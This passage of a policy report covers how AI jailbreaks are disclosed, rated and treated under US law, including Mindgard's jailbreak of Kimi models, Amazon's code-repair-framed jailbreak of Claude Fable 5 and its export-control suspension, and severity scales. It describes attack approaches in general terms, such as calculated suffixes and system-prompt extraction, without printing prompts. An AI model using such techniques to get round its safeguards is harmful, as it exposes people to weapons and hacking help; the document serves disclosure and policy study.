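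Secrecy can also drive researchers away. Most comments on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 were critical, and one user with relevant interests thought an NDA was too much to ask. A few forum comments aren't enough to tell how many capable testers stay out, but those who do have no safe way to report what they find, and some jailbreakers publish on X instead.

Some details can reasonably be kept secret even after a fix, because rewording a blocked prompt has often made it work again, and a prompt that one vendor has blocked may still work on another vendor's model. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also inform governments and other affected vendors at any time.

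Anthropic has already relaxed similar restrictions elsewhere. In May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that Project Glasswing's partners could share their findings with regulators, industry groups and the public if they followed the usual standards for responsible disclosure. These findings are software flaws that partners discovered with the help of Mythos, not jailbreaks of Mythos itself. But unrepaired software flaws can also be dangerous, and Anthropic evidently decided that it could manage that risk without permanent secrecy.

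### Mindgard's report to Moonshot

In July 2026, Mindgard jailbroke two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and got advice on biological weapons and assassinations. It emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, then published its findings in a blog post on 12 September. Mindgard says Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked the company for comment that month (bdnews24, *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits*, 2026, based on the BBC's story).

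Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and had begun an internal review. It told Mindgard that Moonshot's own tests had found that its models refused a high proportion of such requests. If those tests used plain requests, they don't contradict Mindgard's result.

The danger is harder to assess than the failure to reply because, according to Mint, Mindgard did not establish whether the advice would have worked. Such findings also advertise the kind of testing Mindgard sells. Mindgard published 47 days after its first email, sooner than the traditional delay of a few months, though researchers have little reason to wait when a company doesn't answer.

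Even a quick reply from Moonshot would have solved only part of the problem, because Kimi is an open-weight model. Moonshot can add a filter to its own service and close accounts there, but it can't monitor or repair the copies that others have downloaded. Mindgard also believed that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on the computers that host it and reach the internet from them. Moonshot could at least fix that problem on its own service.

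### A shared clearing house

A researcher whose jailbreak works on a dozen models may need a day or more to fill in all the reporting forms, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Their alternative is FLARE-AI, a free website where anyone can describe a flaw in any general-purpose AI system and choose who should receive the report. It has six required questions and shows others only when relevant. It then turns the answers into a standard file that the recipients' software can read.

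One of the recipients is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has collected reports of software flaws and coordinated fixes between companies since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI passes the report to VINCE, CERT/CC's own reporting platform, and specialists review it. If they think it warrants action, they contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a public identification number and publish a notice about it.

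The FLARE-AI website follows earlier plans for a standard report form and a Disclosure Coordination Center, which Myers describes in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*. The form now exists, but when FLARE-AI launched in July 2026 it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house that would verify submitters' identities, grade every jailbreak by one published standard, and notify all affected vendors and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund supported by the vendors, and release figures on how long each vendor took to fix the problems. Independent grading would remove the vendors' conflict of interest. But the clearing house would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

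Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can already share jailbreaks with each other under an information-sharing agreement that the Forum arranged. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use the agreement more and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak that one member receives under an NDA reaches the others.

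Neither the agreement nor FLARE-AI can force a company to repair its model. But CERT/CC can publish a notice without the company's permission, so a vendor that ignores a report can't keep it secret indefinitely.

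## The Fable 5 suspension and the scales for rating a jailbreak

In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon jailbroke it. In response, Anthropic took the model offline worldwide for nearly three weeks. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and there was no accepted scale for measuring it. Anthropic and others have since drafted several scales.

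### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a restricted-access version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Accounts differ on whether the government objected before the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government several times and heard no objection. According to Lawfare, an official said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay the release, but the company had declined.

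The Amazon researchers found that Fable 5 would identify security flaws if they presented the request as code repair. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the government, even though Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Axios reported that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

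At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models online.

Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new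 classifier that blocked Amazon's technique.

### The legal power and its reach

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. The Commerce Department can send one without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. It had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

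The order covered sending the models abroad, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to foreign nationals inside the United States. American law treats such a release as a "deemed export" to the person's home country. The order applied even to Anthropic staff who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that violations carried criminal and civil penalties, and that the requirement had no end date. Greenberg Traurig warned that the order could also affect a business whose software passed foreign employees' requests to Fable 5.

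Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second an odd choice, because Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

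It is also unclear whether using a hosted model exports anything. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the user only sends and receives text. The rule on deemed exports applies to a "release" of technology or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. It has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations.

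The government's best reply may be based on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If that copies the technology, giving access to the model could amount to releasing the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that people can sometimes reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from its machine-readable version, with a lot of work, but the deemed-export rule still excludes the machine-readable version.

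Fable 5 might also export technology through its answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that a dangerous answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. Because the user plainly receives the answer, this argument avoids the problem of what counts as a release. But Rozenshtein wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and Lutnick had restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law went that far.

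Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard Law Review essay, written with the letter available, calls it "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left open whether it had the authority to impose them.

### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which the government had provided only verbal evidence. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would set a standard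 that, if applied to every company, would essentially stop new releases.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, and described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly". A commentator at Lawfare also thought Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns too readily.

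Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. More than 80 executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the security expert Katie Moussouris said that any fix would make the model less useful to people who defend computer systems. Others feared that AI companies would start removing abilities that defenders already relied on. The news site Techzine called the jailbreak minor "at most", but acknowledged knowing little about the specifics. Defenders also had a professional interest in getting the model back.

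On 30 June, Anthropic reported that several less capable models had found the same flaws. It said every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could also write the same exploit demonstration. If so, Amazon had obtained nothing that an attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere.

However, Anthropic's claim that this was only routine defensive work is harder to accept, since Anthropic itself classes exploit development as high-risk in its list of cybersecurity uses. The comparison with other models also covers only what Amazon obtained, not what else the technique might have unlocked. Sacks was concerned that the technique gave access to Mythos's abilities. The obvious test would be to use it to look for flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but does not describe such a test. The government gave no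 details of its concern in the letter.

Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. That judgement concerns the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't show how serious this jailbreak was.

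Anthropic has a stronger case when it objects to recalling a model over any jailbreak at all. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. But according to Sacks, the government had asked for a fix for one known technique. Anthropic completed it in under three weeks, though the fix caused more interruptions to ordinary coding, much as Moussouris had predicted.

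### Anthropic's draft scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The model works at an expert's level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
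| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of target or task |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models and assumes that the attacker already has the technique. A string that took an expert team months to find might therefore score low for discoverability but high for ease, because anyone who obtained it could paste it in. If someone published the string, the jailbreak would become more severe even though the model had not changed.

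The grader adds up the four scores, and the total determines a level:

capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponisation + discoverability → CJS-0 to CJS-4

CJS-0 means "informational", and the other levels run from low to critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders cannot lower the result, but they can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with others that have not yet been fixed.

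The scores are added unless the capability gain is zero, in which case scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. This is the only exception. Suppose newspaper reviews have already revealed the endings of all the publisher's detective novels. A famous prompt that makes the chatbot reveal every ending at the first attempt would score high on the other three axes, but readers would learn nothing they couldn't find in a newspaper. Adding the scores would make this harmless jailbreak look serious.

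Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j, a component of much business software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would get a serious rating. If a jailbroken model produced essentially the same output today, the gain would be zero because every scanner detects the flaw, and the rating would fall to CJS-0.

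A technique that could find only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth even in 2021, so its total might be misleadingly low. Graders could correct this by raising the level, since the draft gives a new, critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would also be CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same things, but on Sacks's account the capability gain would be near the top of the scale. The draft doesn't settle which of them was right, but it gives people a way to test whether a jailbreak is serious instead of arguing over the word. It is also convenient for Anthropic, whose model had just been offline because of a jailbreak that the company's own scale would probably rate as informational.

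### The Frontier Model Forum and other proposals

Techzine noted that OpenAI was missing from Anthropic's list of partners. Its absence matters less for the scale that the Frontier Model Forum published in November 2026, because OpenAI co-founded the Forum. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the scale is meant to provide a common way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, so that developers know which weaknesses need attention.

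Version 1.0 closely resembles Anthropic's draft. It scores a jailbreak from zero to three on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, then combines the scores into a rating from low to critical, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

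Here too, a jailbreak with no capability gain scores zero, however broad or easy to use it is. For example, attackers can already pay criminals to flood a website with traffic, so a jailbreak that only helps them do this scores zero unless the attack is better than what they could buy. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scoring zero may still be harmful, and that developers should still deal with it under their ordinary policies. The top score for capability gain, three, goes to a jailbreak that makes the model about as capable as it would be without safeguards. This could cause confusion with a weak model, because if its unprotected version is no better than existing tools, a complete jailbreak fits the descriptions of both zero and three.

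CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Three roughly match the industry scales. The fourth is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Neither industry scale has a separate score for depth, though a serious cyberattack usually takes many steps.

| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum 1.0 | CNAS proposal |
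|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of uses | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | No separate axis |
| Who can get it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Length of task | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |
| Subjects covered | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Any |
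| Result | Level from 0 to 4 | Low to critical | A judgement, without points |

An older score leaves out capability gain altogether. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors affected + 0.15 × models affected + 0.3 × subjects covered + 0.3 × quality of answers)

Each quantity is a share between 0 and 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and gets answers of 80% quality:

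10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95

This formula rates a jailbreak as worse if it works on many companies' models. Anthropic's scale may rate the same jailbreak as less severe, because an attacker who can get the answer from another model gains less from the model being rated. The formula suits someone coordinating repairs, who needs to know how many vendors to warn, while Anthropic's scale suits someone deciding whether to withdraw one model, who needs to know what withdrawing it would prevent.

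### Who grades, against what baseline, and with what force

Anthropic plans to use its scale to decide how fast to respond, and promises to start deploying protections immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. This leaves the developer with the same conflict of interest as in its bug bounties, and the ban on lowering a level offers little protection if the developer has chosen the scores that produced it. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by AI companies will lack credibility and would prefer a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that sets software security standards. (The article's author helped found OWASP's own project for scoring AI vulnerabilities.)

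CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on models from across the industry. These tests could have produced the evidence missing from the argument over Fable 5. But officials can have conflicts of interest too, so a grader would have to be independent of both the government and the developer. When the government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

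The choice of baseline may matter even more than the choice of grader. Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, including with other companies' models. If the baseline includes abilities that attackers can get as cheaply as through FAR.AI's $24 jailbreak of Grok 4.5, one poorly protected model lowers the severity ratings of jailbreaks on every other model of similar ability. Such a baseline is reasonable when deciding whether to withdraw a single product, since attackers will use whatever is easiest. But ratings can then fall across the industry while attackers become more capable. Techzine expects models as capable as Mythos to be freely available within a few years, and by then a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos's present abilities might score zero.

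A rating also leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a model that can control a company's live systems than on a customer-service chatbot. Software security has had the same problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a method that considers more circumstances, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

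None of these scales binds a government. The industry drafts are voluntary, and CNAS can only recommend a process. The regulation Lutnick cited depends on the risk of military-intelligence use, not the severity of a jailbreak, so the Commerce Department could try to restrict another model over a jailbreak the industry had rated zero. Anthropic has promised to notify the government about significant jailbreaks and wants regulations that apply equally to all frontier developers. Rozenshtein thinks Congress would have to set the standards and procedure. Without such a law, a company could cite a low rating to argue against a suspension, but the rating would give it no right to keep its model online.

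## Jailbreak research under United States law

The Amazon researchers who jailbroke Fable 5 had a powerful employer, whose chief executive took their concern to the government. A university researcher who found the same jailbreak would lack that backing, and she would probably have broken Anthropic's terms to find it. Under American law, a vendor could bring three claims against her: breach of contract, unauthorised access to its computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Breach of contract is the easiest to prove. The two statutes carry heavier penalties, but an ordinary jailbreak prompt probably violates neither.

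### What the terms forbid

Chatbot users usually have to accept the vendor's terms of service to open an account. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research, reported that these terms can prohibit users from bypassing safety mechanisms and limit how many requests they send. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in 2026 that testing a model for harmful answers still broke developers' usage policies. The clearest exceptions are vendors' own programmes, such as the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties, which permit testing but require secrecy.

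The usual penalty is losing the account. Midjourney closed Reid Southen's account while he was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. He opened two more, and Midjourney closed those too and kept his subscription fees. It also added a warning to its terms that people who tried to violate intellectual property rights through the service could face legal action or a permanent ban. Southen still finished the project. Another team left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak experiments, partly because its developer, Baidu, suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts.

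A ban does more harm to a researcher who needs the same account for other work. A group of academics told the Copyright Office that this risk alone could deter people from testing a model's safeguards.

A vendor could also sue for breach of contract, for which American courts normally award compensation but not punitive damages. A few hundred prompts cause little loss beyond the computing and the staff time spent investigating, so a lawsuit would seldom be worth the expense, though the threat of one may stop a researcher who has no lawyer.

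Longpre and other academics reported in 2024 that independent evaluators concentrated on Meta's open models because researchers who download an open-weight model have no account to lose. Closed models therefore get less outside testing, and results from open models are a poor substitute because those models tend to be much easier to jailbreak.

### Whether a jailbreak is unauthorised access

Congress passed the CFAA in 1986, when only about 2,000 computers were connected to the internet. The law makes it a crime to use an internet-connected computer "without authorization" or to "exceed authorized access". *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), by the digital rights group EFF, argues that the law fails to explain these terms. The statute does define exceeding access, but the definition depends on what the user is "entitled" to obtain, which is also unclear. Companies can also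 sue under the CFAA, so a vendor doesn't have to persuade a prosecutor to act.

If breaking a website's terms made access unauthorised, people could commit a federal crime by lying about their age on a dating site. The Supreme Court rejected a similarly broad reading of the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The majority, which compared access to a gate that is either up or down, held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed into that part of the computer, whatever his reason for going there.

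In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether a contract can make access to a computer unauthorized or whether only a technical barrier can. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* concludes that the ruling brought some clarity but did not completely settle the disagreement among the appeals courts.

*hiQ v. LinkedIn* went further towards a technical test. The company hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. In 2019, the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled that this probably did not violate the CFAA, because the profiles were not protected by a password or other login. Sacharoff, in the *William & Mary Law Review*, describes this as partly adopting a code-based test, under which access is unauthorised only if the intruder bypasses a software barrier.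 The Supreme Court sent the case back after *Van Buren*, and the appeals court reached the same conclusion in 2022. Later that year, however, a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

A third case, *Sandvig v. Sessions*, concerned academic research. The computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove planned to study employment websites using fake accounts, which they knew the sites' terms prohibited. They and others challenged the CFAA in 2016, before anyone had prosecuted them. In 2020, the judge concluded that the provision they had challenged did not make it a crime to break a public website's terms, and dismissed the case without deciding whether the provision was constitutional.

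None of these cases involved a language model. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Kumar, 2024) examines how the law applies to prompts that defeat a model's safety instructions. It begins with a March 2024 working paper in which 23 AI experts called for legal and technical protection for researchers. The experts' concerns included uncertainty about how the CFAA applies to platforms such as ChatGPT.

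A vendor can reasonably argue that a jailbreak is unauthorised access, because its safeguards include technical barriers as well as terms of service. A classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents is one such barrier, and the attacker gets past it by deception. Because a classifier is code, the code-based test that helped hiQ would not obviously help the attacker.

The researcher can reply that the vendor gave her an account and invited her to send text. She types her jailbreak prompt into the same box as any other message, and the same program processes it. *Van Buren* was about parts of a computer, such as files, folders and databases, that a person may or may not be allowed to enter. The answer that the model refuses to give isn't stored in an off-limits folder. The model writes it on request, so a jailbreak changes the model's output without giving the user access to another part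 of the computer.

The researcher's argument is the better one for an ordinary jailbreak, but it is weaker in a few situations. A hidden system prompt is stored text that the vendor has chosen not to show, so extracting it is more like opening a closed file. A jailbroken agent that reads another customer's documents, or runs code on its host computer, has accessed something that is off limits in the ordinary sense. Restricted tiers are harder to classify. For example, Anthropic reserves some cybersecurity abilities for approved organisations, and a court might see a jailbreak that unlocked them for anyone else as passing a closed gate.

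### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, according to a CyberScoop article on AI research. The department defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must avoid harming people and use the results mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. IBM (2025) uses a very similar definition in its promise to researchers.

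It is unclear how much research on AI models counts as security research. A jailbreak that gets a model to write malware fits the definition fairly well, because a safeguard has failed against a deliberate attack. A study of whether a model rates job applicants differently by race fits poorly, because nobody has attacked the model and it may be working as designed. Tests for hate speech or sexual images fall somewhere in between.

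The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on internet policy, suggested a way to close this gap. Copyright law's exemption for security research also refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability", and NTIA asked the Copyright Office to read those words as including some biased, discriminatory or infringing outputs. The Office declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption. Its refusal doesn't bind the Justice Department, but it leaves researchers who study bias without an official statement they can rely on.

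The department has shown some sympathy for such research. In April 2024, the head of its computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of research into whether AI systems are trustworthy and safe, but the letter made no promise about prosecutions. The 2022 policy guides only federal prosecutors, and the department can change it without asking Congress. States have their own computer crime laws, and vendors can still bring civil claims.

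### The 2024 ruling on technical locks

Section 1201 forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. The ban can also hinder lawful uses, so the Copyright Office holds a review every three years, after which the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular kinds of work for the next three. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, recommends an exemption only if most of the evidence supports one, according to the final rule from the last review (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024).

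In that review, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy supported his request and wanted the exemption to also cover research into other harmful outputs, such as sexual images and copied material. A group of academics supported the wider exemption, for what they called "trustworthiness" research.

An association of app developers, two groups that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of creative industries opposed the petition. They argued that it was far too broad, since manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and disc players. They also thought it was too early to make rules through this process while lawmakers were still working on AI. They said the supporters had not identified any lock that researchers needed to break. In their view, the obstacle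 was the vendors' terms, which the Copyright Office has no power to change.

Another problem with the supporters' draft was that, on systems the researcher didn't own, it would have protected only research that the system's owner or operator had authorised. But all the difficulties the supporters described came from vendors that had not given permission, and a researcher with permission would not have needed the exemption.

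The Register recommended no exemption, and the Librarian adopted all of her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). She considered the research valuable and probably fair use, but rejected the petition because she did not think Section 1201 was preventing the research. The table gives her conclusions about each method the supporters described.

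| Method | The Register's conclusion | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account with valid details, even after a ban | Not circumvention | Hacking a login system could be |
| Waiting between requests to stay within a rate limit | Closer to following the rules than breaking them | Little |
| Changing IP address to avoid a rate limit | Does not appear to be circumvention | She had little evidence to work from |
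| Jailbreak prompts | Unlikely to be circumvention | NTIA disagrees about prompts that extract a hidden system prompt |
| Calculated suffixes | May be no different from other jailbreak prompts | Of the jailbreaks she considered, the most like traditional circumvention |
| Fine-tuning away a model's refusals | A claim would face "several challenges" | She discussed it only briefly |

On jailbreaks, she reasons that the law protects a measure only if people normally need "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the owner's authority, to get access. A password qualifies because the user has to supply it. Filters, system prompts and refusal training do not qualify, even though they block some requests, because a chatbot answers an almost unlimited variety of prompts without any such step.

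The U.S. Copyright Office found no evidence that a jailbreak prompt circumvents a safeguard, even if the safeguard counts as an access control. The system processes the prompt like any other and fails to block it. If the vendor then closes the user's account, it does so because it has decided that she broke its terms, not because she circumvented an access control.

This second part is less certain for calculated suffixes. A suffix serves only to defeat the model's training, so it looks more like a lock pick than a persona does. The Register pointed out that a cleverly worded prompt, or even an innocent one, can have the same effect. Even so, she wrote only that suffixes "may not" bypass the training any more than those prompts do.

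The Register's disagreement with NTIA matters more in practice, because many researchers try to extract system prompts. NTIA argues that the vendor has trained the model not to reveal its system prompt in ordinary operation, so a prompt that extracts it circumvents a technical measure. Extracting a system prompt is also more likely to involve a copyrighted work than most jailbreaks are, since somebody wrote the system prompt and may own the copyright. An ordinary jailbreak may not give the user access to anything protected by copyright. The Register noted that nobody had conclusively determined whether copyright covers AI models, and that users of a hosted service may never access the model itself.

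The Register also wanted better evidence that fear of Section 1201 was stopping research. The supporters cited Southen's bans and the suspensions at Baidu, but neither involved a claim under the statute. Many researchers had tested jailbreaks on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without reporting any trouble. The Register wanted a concrete example of a project that someone had dropped or changed, though she did not insist on proof of threatened lawsuits. Such examples are hard to document, because people seldom publish papers about experiments they were afraid to run. But the supporters could have collected statements from researchers about particular abandoned projects, and the statements they submitted described the fear only in general terms.

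She worried that exempting one kind of AI research might even do harm, by leading people to assume that every other kind was illegal, when it probably wasn't.

The opponents therefore won by arguing that getting past a model's guardrails gives nobody more or less access to a copyrighted work, which a researcher could also argue in her own defence. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning "good news" and describes the Office as having clarified that common research techniques alone do not violate Section 1201. The Office's own wording is more cautious, with frequent qualifiers such as "unlikely" and "on this record". The Office's analysis also covers only hosted services, and a court could disagree with it.

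The next review is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office has sorted the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters' evidence is due by 7 December 2026, opponents' by 22 February 2027 and replies by 22 March. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a full hearing. The exemption for security research should therefore continue until October 2030, as Blaze and Bellovin requested in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. But that exemption applies to devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, or to systems whose owner has agreed to the testing, so it does little for someone testing a hosted chatbot without permission.

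### Safe harbours

If contracts are the main obstacle to jailbreak research, vendors can remove it themselves. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a March 2024 working paper by Longpre and 22 others, proposed that vendors make two promises to researchers who test their models in good faith and follow set rules for disclosing what they find. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them for this testing, and the technical safe harbour is a promise not to close their accounts for it.

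Researchers need protection from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because a promise not to sue does little for someone who can no longer use the model. The working paper acknowledged that legal protection would not prevent suspensions. When the Register rejected the petition, she quoted that passage as evidence that an exemption from Section 1201 would not solve the researchers' problem. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) likewise argues that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who reveal flaws. It points out that Congress encourages companies to offer bounties and legal protection for security research but has not done the same for AI safety.

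The technical promise is much harder for a vendor to make because closing accounts is one of its main defences against automated attacks, and someone who wants help with a weapon can claim to be a researcher. The working paper proposed letting independent reviewers, such as universities, decide who qualifies, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. Vetting through universities would work well for academics but badly for the hobbyists who have found many of the best-known jailbreaks. Anyone could appeal, but they would lose access while they waited.

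On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that extends its Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which dates from 2022 and is used by many organisations for ordinary security research. CyberScoop reports that the new version is meant to cover AI safety and other research into unintended behaviour and outputs. That would address much of the doubt about what counts as security, because a researcher studying bias, for example, would no longer have to argue that a biased answer is a vulnerability.

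But HackerOne can't give permission to test another company's model. The text protects a researcher only if the organisation that runs the system has adopted it, so she has to check that organisation's policy before she starts. She may need to check the policies of two companies. If a bank's chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, for example, a promise from OpenAI would not stop the bank from closing her account or suing her. HackerOne raised this problem with the Copyright Office in 2024.

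These promises also depend on good faith, which can be disputed. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the guide to its older standard, excludes research done for extortion, advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct beforehand, and defers to the usual practices of the security profession in disputes. Jailbreak research has fewer settled practices than software security. Vendors and researchers still disagree about how long to keep a jailbreak secret, for example, so a researcher who publishes after 47 days, as Mindgard did, might meet one company's standard of good faith but not another's.

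### A banned researcher and her second account

Suppose a university researcher sends 300 jailbreak prompts from her own paid account to test whether a chatbot will write malware. The vendor closes the account. She opens another in her own name, with a different card and email address, and finishes the experiment. She then publishes a paper that explains the technique but leaves out the harmful answers. The vendor has not adopted a safe harbour.

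| Step | Contract | CFAA | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She tests the prompts | Breach, if the terms forbid bypassing safeguards | Probably no violation, because she had permission to use the service | Probably no violation |
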